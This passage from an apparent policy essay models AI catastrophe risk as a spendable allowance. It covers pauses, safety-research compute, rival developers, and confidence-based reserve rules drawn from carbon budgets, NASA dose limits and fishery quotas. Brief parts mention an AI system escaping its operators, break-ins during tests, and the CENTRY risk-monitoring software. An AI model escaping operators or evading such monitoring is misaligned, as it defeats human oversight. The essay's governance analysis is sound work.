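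That benefit disappears if a rapid jump is dangerous in itself. Gan assumes that an advance of a given size carries the same step hazard at any speed. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left idle under an international agreement could cause a very fast advance once the agreement ends. If that happens, the pause and the jump together could use more of the allowance than steady progress would.

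### Choosing before the technology is known

Regulators could avoid the delay altogether by diverting computing power from customers to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates how much this would lower the risk if customers lost 11.5% of the services they would receive during the 18 months, about two months' worth. Raising safety research's share of computing power from 5% to 14.8% throughout lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the extra research at the beginning, with the same loss to customers, lowers it to 51%, which is still 71 points. The early research helps more because what it finds protects all later systems, and customers lose less while the models are still weak.

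In the same paper, Gan considers a regulator who does not know how safety research works. Gan compares 13 versions of the technology, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, whether it also speeds up capability research, and whether danger continues after the last advance. The regulator must fix the shares of computing power in advance, and chooses the shares that minimise its largest possible regret. Regret is the extra risk compared with what the regulator would have chosen had it known the technology.

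In the ten versions where safety research does not speed up capability research, regret is at most 0.15 percentage points. The delay from a given split and the share of the allowance it uses do not depend on how productive safety research is, and the ranking of the splits that fit within the allowance barely changes. In the other three versions, regret is as high as 5.9 points. Finding out whether safety research speeds up capability research would remove that regret, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

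This result is about choosing among fixed splits that customers can afford, and Gan does not test productivity so low that it would change who should pay. The chosen split has little regret, but it still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe in the version where danger continues after the last advance, and full information would hardly have helped. A planner with a cumulative allowance needs to know how productive safety research is, because that determines whether any split that customers can afford stays within the allowance.

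Measuring the productivity of safety research would begin with knowing how much of it developers do. Anthropic estimated, using labels it described as best-effort, that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. Connecting that work to a fall in hazard is harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research in the past few years. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but no basis for a guarantee.

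### Rivals, lost benefits and lost lives

The most common objection to delay concerns rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival country six months behind the leader. The rival needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because about four fifths of its early progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and it has fewer of these left to learn from as the gap closes. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The rival's systems are dangerous too. In this model, a monthly ceiling or a rule restricting research to older models lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the world's, because both rules slow the leader late, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability.

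Both countries could pause together so that neither gains on the other. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly resumes can reach the paused frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under 6 after two years, and the agreement is worth the cost of monitoring for only about 19 months. Shared, verified safety research extends that period to 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 32.

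Companies within one country face a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three companies racing for commercial leadership with the same companies under a common rule that serves their joint interest. The racing companies take 18 months and run a 75% risk, while the common rule would stretch development to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. When one slows alone, the others slow only part of the way. The 18 months are an input, since Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose the assumed research share. The comparison still supports the conclusion that a single company's delay achieves much less than a common rule, though not that delay is useless.

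In his 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom focuses instead on people alive now, who will all die eventually if nothing changes. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal illness, and argues that even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting if superintelligence could greatly extend their lives. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to advanced capability and pausing briefly before full deployment. He lists a build-up of unused computing power among the ways a pause can backfire.

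By a rough calculation from Jones's figures, if AI would halve the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, each year of delay leads to the deaths of an extra 0.5% of people. In expected deaths, that equals a 0.5% chance of everyone dying. With a full-speed risk of 75%, Gan's year-long pause lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, seventy times as much. If the pause cuts the hazard in the same proportion at lower levels of risk, it prevents as many expected deaths as it causes when the full-speed risk is about 0.8%, or 2.4% if safety research is a quarter as productive. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for human extinction through AI is below both thresholds and the median specialist's 3% is above both, so people who accept the same arithmetic may still disagree about delay.

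Anyone who counts future generations, or thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, should accept more delay than this. Someone who expects AI to end nearly all deaths should accept less delay, and their break-even risk roughly doubles.

Bostrom's late pause does badly in Gan's model unless safety research improves with capability. But the model treats a system as equally dangerous whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. A developer that keeps a strong system secured in-house may face much less state hazard than one that has released it. If so, a pause before release would add less risk than Gan's figures suggest.

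### Caution when the source of the danger is unknown

The same simplification affects what counts as caution. In Gan's model, state hazard depends on how capable the strongest system is and not on how much people use it, so a pause that gives all computing power to customers adds no danger through the extra use. This assumption may be reasonable for a system that needs only one chance to escape its operators, but it is hard to accept for misuse, where doubling the number of users doubles the number of people who have the chance to cause harm.

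If the state hazard depends on how much existing systems are used, reducing deployment lowers it but not the step hazard of the next advance. Pausing training postpones the step hazard, including the danger of crossing any hidden threshold, but leaves existing systems running. Safety research can lower both hazards.

Suppose a normal year, with one new model and ordinary use of the existing ones, takes 6 points from the balance. The planner doesn't know whether the new model takes 5 of them and use takes 1, or the reverse. The table gives the points used in each case.

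| Action for the year | 5 points from the new model, 1 from use | 1 point from the new model, 5 from use |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 6 | 6 |
| Pause training | 1 | 5 |
| Halve the use of existing systems | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Safety work that lowers both hazards by a third | 4 | 4 |
| Pause training and halve use | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With a balance of 5 points and equal odds, pausing training saves more on average than any other single action. But it also carries an even chance of using up the entire balance in a year when the developer trains nothing. Halving use as well takes away half of customers' services, but guarantees that at least half the balance remains. Safety work saves the same 2 points in both cases, but only if it lowers the hazard by a third, and the productivity of safety research is the least certain number in these models.

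Sorting incidents by whether they happened in testing or in use would give some evidence about the split. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened during tests, so limiting customers' access would not have prevented them. But developers and evaluators watch tests more closely than ordinary use, so a count of known incidents probably understates the danger from use.

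## Rules for holding part of the allowance back

A regulator can guarantee that part of the balance is kept by pausing training and halving the use of existing systems, but few regulators would do both every year. A regulator could also set a written rule in advance for how much of an uncertain balance developers may spend and what evidence would release the rest. Climate scientists, NASA and American fishery managers have all used margins of this kind.

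### Spending what is there with 95% confidence

Under the simplest rule, developers may spend only as much as the balance contains with a stated probability, such as 95%. Suppose that the balance is lognormal, with a median of 5 points, and that its logarithm has a standard deviation of s. The true balance then has a 5% chance of lying below

5 × e^(−1.645s),

because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle. If s is 1, developers may spend 0.19 of the median, or about 1 point. If s is 0.5, they may spend 0.44 of it, or 2.2 points. Halving s therefore more than doubles the permitted spending, even though the best guess stays the same.

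A lognormal distribution can't represent a balance below zero, which an AI allowance may have. For an allowance of 8 points, the regulator needs an upper estimate of the risk already taken, which it subtracts from 8. In the table, the best guess stays at 3 points while its uncertainty varies.

| 95% range for the risk already taken | Balance at 50% confidence | At 80% confidence | At 95% confidence |
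|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10 each way | 5 | none | none |
| A factor of 5 | 5 | 2.0 | none |
| A factor of 3 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| A factor of 2 | 5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

The top row shows the range that is defensible today. With that range, the upper estimate of the risk already taken is 21 points, so a regulator who adopted the 95% rule would have to stop all further spending, even if the allowance were 20 points.

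Choosing a 95% confidence level involves a judgment about how harmful it is to overdraw the allowance. If K is the harm of an overdrawn point divided by its benefit, a confidence level of 95% corresponds to K = 20, 80% to K = 5 and 50% to K = 2. Regulators who copy 95% from statistics, where it is only a convention, accept K = 20 without discussing it.

The rule limits how much of the allowance can be used in total, but not how quickly. With 2.6 points available, a discount rate of 5% and r = 0.5, the cake-eating formula gives a starting rate of 0.26 points a year.

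### Carbon budgets

The closest precedent is the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before global warming passes a given temperature. Scientists do not know exactly how much warming each tonne causes, or how forests, oceans and frozen soils will respond. According to RealClimate (2021), thawing permafrost and other feedbacks lower the budget by 26 billion tonnes for each further degree of warming, give or take 97 billion.

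The UN's climate panel publishes carbon budgets for several probabilities and leaves the choice of margin to the people who use them. As RealClimate points out, they must choose both a temperature to avoid and a chance of avoiding it. *What is left in the global carbon budget?*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, gives the panel's figures from the start of 2020. The budget was 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C and 300 billion for an 83% chance. For 2°C, the figures were 1,350 and 900 billion. Raising the chance from 50% to 83% reduced the budget by between a third and two fifths, about as much as it would with a lognormal balance and an s of 0.5. Even a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C reduced the budget to 400 billion tonnes, according to Gieseke and Meinshausen's *Carbon Budget*.

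A few years later, whether any carbon budget remained depended on the chosen probability. World Energy Data's *The remaining budget for a reliable chance (83%) of not exceeding 1.5˚C* quotes a 2023 estimate of 250 billion tonnes for a 50% chance, with a range of −170 to 840 billion. At 83% confidence, the world had already exceeded its budget. No one was responsible for stopping emissions at that point, and fossil-fuel emissions reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*.

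The carbon budget has also shrunk by more than emissions alone explain. IGCC, a scientific initiative that updates the main climate indicators every year, estimates that from the start of 2026 the world can emit 130 billion tonnes and still have a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. That is 370 billion tonnes less than the estimate for 2020. Six years of emissions at 2025's rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, including those from land-use change, account for roughly 250 billion of the fall. The other 120 billion or so must come from revised estimates. An AI regulator who subtracted only new activity from the first estimate of the remaining allowance would miss such revisions.

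### Astronauts and fish

NASA used a confidence rule for its astronauts' cancer risk. Few people have been exposed to the heavy particles found in space, so the risk estimates rely mainly on data from atomic bomb survivors and laboratory experiments. NASA's former standard capped the added lifetime chance of dying of cancer at 3%, and NASA had to be 95% confident that an astronaut was under the cap. If the upper estimate was three times the central one, for example, the astronaut had to stop flying when the central estimate reached 1%.

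Because the estimated risk depended on age and sex, young women reached the limit after less time in space than older men. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies supported NASA's plan for a single limit, and in 2022 NASA adopted a career dose limit of 600 millisieverts for everyone. NASA set it at the dose where the average estimate of a 35-year-old woman's risk reached 3%, so the limit no longer included the 95% margin.

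A dose is much easier to track than a probability, since a small detector can measure it and doses add up. A regulator could similarly replace points with a fixed number of company-months, but the hazard of a company-month changes with every new model, whereas a millisievert carries much the same risk from one flight to the next. The regulator would have to revise the number at each release, using the hazard estimates that the fixed number was supposed to replace.

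American fishery managers set their margins each year. Since 2006, the law has required annual catch limits, and the regional councils that set them may not exceed the level their scientific advisers recommend. The advisers start from the catch that would amount to overfishing and lower it because they are unsure of that figure. The Pacific council used the lognormal formula, with s = 0.36 for well-studied stocks and 1.44 for the least studied. It often accepted a 45% chance of overfishing, which lowers the catch by 4% for a well-studied stock and by 17% for one of the least studied. At a 5% chance, the cuts would be 45% and 91%.

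A thin margin is easier to defend for fish than for AI, since an overfished stock can often recover and scientists can assess it again. Even so, the council's advisers later found the original margins too small. The value of 0.36 came from comparing successive assessments of the same stocks, which reveals little about errors that all the assessments share. The advisers raised the value to 0.5 and made it grow with every year since the last assessment.

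New England's usual margin, about a quarter, was too small to absorb a threefold error in the estimate of Gulf of Maine cod. Scientists judged in 2008 that the cod were recovering, but their 2011 assessment found only about a third as many spawning fish by weight as they had estimated. Regulators cut the catch limit by 77% for 2013.

### When a confidence rule goes wrong

Suppose two programmes each have a 95% chance of having 8 points left. In the other 5% of cases, the first has 1 point left and the second is already overdrawn by 20. A confidence rule allows developers to spend 8 points in each, because it limits the chance of an overdraft but not its size. Value at risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed only rarely, has the same problem.

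Confidence rules can also discourage regulators from gathering evidence. Suppose the balance has a 96% chance of being 10 points and a 4% chance of being zero. At 95% confidence, developers may spend all 10 points. If a free audit revealed the balance, they could spend 10 points in 96% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 9.6. A regulator who wants the most spending that the rule allows would therefore refuse the audit. The management scientist R. A. Blau pointed out in 1974 that rules of this kind can give information a negative value.

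The audit may also show that it is too late to comply. If developers have spent 6 points when the audit finds that the balance was zero from the start, no later decision can bring the chance of an overdraft back below 5%. Stopping, slowing down and carrying on all break the rule equally, so the regulator has no guidance when it needs guidance most. Climate economists ran into this problem with the 2°C target. Nobody could be certain of staying below 2°C, so good enough evidence might one day show that the target was out of reach.

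A regulator could apply the 5% limit to the whole plan before the audit, rather than to each result. Developers could then plan to spend all 10 points whatever the audit finds, because the overall chance of an overdraft is only 4%. But a regulator who learned from the audit that nothing was left would still have to allow the spending, because the audit might have found something else.

### Putting a price on the overdraft

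These problems arise because the regulator counts the benefits of spending but accounts for the harm of an overdraft only by setting a limit. Without the audit, spending 10 points leads to an expected overdraft of 4% of those points, or 0.4 points. If each overdrawn point does 20 times as much harm as good, that spending is worth 10 − 20 × 0.4 = 2 points of benefit. With the audit it is worth 9.6, so the regulator should be willing to give up as much as 7.6 points of benefit for the audit.

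Climate economists have proposed a similar remedy, cost-risk analysis, in which the planner minimises the cost of cutting emissions plus a penalty on the probability of crossing the temperature limit. Because this is a form of expected utility, the planner welcomes free information. But a penalty on the probability alone ignores the size of the overshoot, so a planner who has certainly crossed the limit has no reason to hold back. The economists therefore also suggest measuring by how many degrees and for how many years the temperature exceeds the limit.

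For AI, the natural measure is the overdraft in points. If each overdrawn point does the same harm, the planner stops at exactly the spending that a confidence rule would allow, and the only gain is that audits become welcome. The size of the overdraft starts to matter when the harm grows faster than the overdraft. Suppose that each point spent brings a benefit of 1 and that an overdraft of x points does harm of kx². The next point is then worth spending as long as

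2k × expected overdraft < 1.

With k = 2, developers stop spending when the expected overdraft reaches a quarter of a point. Of the two programmes above, the one whose bad case leaves 1 point can spend 6 points, and the one whose bad case is an overdraft of 20 points can spend none.

An institution could require developers to stop when the expected overdraft reaches 0.25 points, a rule as easy to write down as a confidence level. Today's estimates of the risk taken so far span a factor of ten. With an allowance of 8 points, the expected overdraft is already 2.2 points, so developers would have to stop. If the estimates spanned a factor of two and the best guess were still 3 points, developers could spend about 4.2 points.

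The regulator still has to choose k, and people will disagree about it. The climate economists acknowledge the same difficulty with their price for crossing the limit, but argue that such a price may be easier to set than a monetary value for every form of damage. Stating k also makes the disagreement public. The expected overdraft depends heavily on the worst cases, for which there is the least evidence. A regulator could guard against this by reporting both figures and investigating when they support different decisions.

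### What a better measurement is worth

An audit would change the best guess as well as the range. Suppose it narrowed the range for the risk already taken from a factor of ten to a factor of two. The 95% rule permits no spending before the audit, but there is a 64% chance that it would permit some afterwards. In the other 36% of cases, society would learn that it should stop. Across all possible results, permitted spending after the audit averages 2.9 points.

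Developers whom the rule has stopped from spending therefore stand to gain from an audit, while those allowed to spend, like the ones with 10 points in the example, may lose that permission. Regulators cannot rely on developers to volunteer for audits, and should make audits a condition of spending.

Climate estimates suggest that measurement can be very valuable. Held (2015) puts the value of perfect climate information at hundreds of billions of euros a year if governments hold to a 2°C policy. Better evidence has also freed part of a budget. According to Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about when world may pass 1.5C*, a narrower range for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide slightly raised the budget for a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C but hardly changed the budget for a 50% chance, so the margin between them shrank.

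Even valuable measurements can lose their funding. Forster et al. (2026) warn in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that funding choices and politics increasingly threaten the data behind the annual updates. A levy on the AI companies that want to spend the allowance could pay for audits, provided that the companies don't choose the auditors.

### Keeping a running account

A regulator applying any of these rules for more than a year needs an account with written procedures for its entries. The regulator might start with the upper estimate of the risk already taken, enter new activity at an upper estimate of its hazard, and raise old entries when new evidence shows they were too low.

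In the bottom row of the table, 2.6 points are available at 95% confidence. If the best guess of the hazard is 0.05 points per company-month and the regulator knows it to within a factor of two, the upper estimate is 0.09. After 20 company-months, the regulator has charged 1.8 points, although the best guess is 1.0, and 0.8 points are left.

Now an incident reveals that a flaw in the tests hid half the danger of these models. The past 20 company-months were therefore twice as dangerous as the account shows. Correcting the charge for those months raises it to 3.6 points, so the account is about 1 point overdrawn and spending has to stop. If the regulator doubled only the charge for future months, developers could continue for almost five more company-months. If the same flaw affected the tests behind the opening entry, the regulator would have to raise that entry too.

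Adding up upper estimates is too cautious if their errors are independent. In that case, a charge of about 1.2 points for the 20 monthly estimates would be enough for 95% confidence in the total. If all 20 share the same error, the charge should be 1.8 points. Because AI tests share flaws, the higher charge is the better default until someone shows that the errors are independent.

The regulator can return points when evidence narrows a range. If an investigation estimated the hazard to within a factor of 1.5, the charge for the 20 company-months would fall from 1.8 to 1.4 points, and the other 0.4 points would become available. A quiet year is very weak evidence, so it should release almost nothing. The account also needs a standing entry for incidents not yet reported.

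The regulator has to keep part of the allowance for the shutdown itself. If existing systems use 0.1 points a month and their operators need six months to withdraw them, ordering a halt when the balance reaches zero would exceed the allowance by 0.6 points. The regulator must therefore give the order while at least 0.6 points remain.

### Continual tracking in CENTRY

*CENTRY* describes software that would continuously monitor an AI system's risk. The software predicts how the system will respond to its next request and compares the prediction with the actual response. It uses the difference to estimate whether the system's datasets, hardware or models are the likely source of risk. It restricts any component whose rating exceeds a threshold, then updates its estimates.

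The worked example is an invented assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. It normally answers cautiously, and the software puts the probability of a confident answer without sources at 4%. When the assistant gives such an answer, the software calculates a 98% chance that the risk from its data is elevated, which is above the 30% threshold. The assistant must then find agreement between two approved sources before it answers confidently, and the software predicts that this will reduce that chance to 2%.

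Once the rating falls, the whole budget is available again. The paper bounds how far and for how long the ratings exceed their thresholds during one episode, but it doesn't carry that total into the next.

The paper also proves that the true risks stay within their budgets for a fixed number of steps with a chosen probability, if the software estimates the chance of a breach accurately enough. Suppose the accepted chance of a breach is 1%, spread evenly over three components and 30 steps. The proof then allows each estimate to be too low by at most about 1 in 9,000. Nobody could check estimates that precisely for a catastrophe that has never happened.

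The paper reports no experimental tests and describes the numbers in its example as illustrative. But any regulator could today adopt its rule that a higher estimate of risk must never lead to a weaker response.

### Raids, shaded estimates and lost benefits

The most obvious objection to a reserve is that regulators will be tempted to spend it when that is convenient. *Moving targets* (2015) models a similar temptation in climate policy. In 2000, the model's regulators aim to stabilise the atmosphere at 450 parts per million, but they put off most of the cuts and trust their successors to make them. The successors do the same, and the concentration peaks at 570. An AI regulator who spends the reserve this year and promises a stricter one next year would make the same mistake.

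A separate body could control the reserve, much as fishery councils may not exceed their scientists' recommendations. It would release points only for kinds of evidence listed in advance. A government that wanted points without such evidence would have to raise the allowance openly and give its reasons. This would prevent a government from presenting a larger allowance as a technical adjustment, though a determined one could still raise it.

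Developers also have a reason to make their estimates look more certain than they are. With a median balance of 5 points, lowering s from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the permitted spending at 95% confidence from 2.2 to 2.6 points, and an outsider would struggle to prove that 0.4 was wrong. The Pacific council's method suggests a defence. The regulator could set a default s for each category of evidence, with large values for new kinds of models, and accept a smaller one only if assessors not chosen by the developer support it. The regulator could also check how often later evidence pushes a figure above its original upper estimate. If this happens more than one time in twenty, all the ranges are too narrow. This check only compares estimates with later estimates, so it would miss errors that are never discovered.

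The worst consequence of a reserve may be that people never receive some of the benefits. Suppose that the balance really is 5 points and that benefits follow the square-root formula of the earlier examples. With s = 1, a regulator who applies the 95% rule and never learns more gives up 56% of the value of the full balance. With s = 0.5, the loss is 34%. If AI would speed up medical research, some of that loss is measured in lives. Supporters of a reserve can reply that much of the loss is only a delay, because better measurement would release points later. That reply is weak if nobody funds the measurement.

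A regulator who finds the loss too high can lower the confidence level, but should then justify the value of K that the new level implies. With K = 3, 67% confidence is enough. If s is 1, developers may then spend 0.65 of the median balance, more than three times as much as at 95%.
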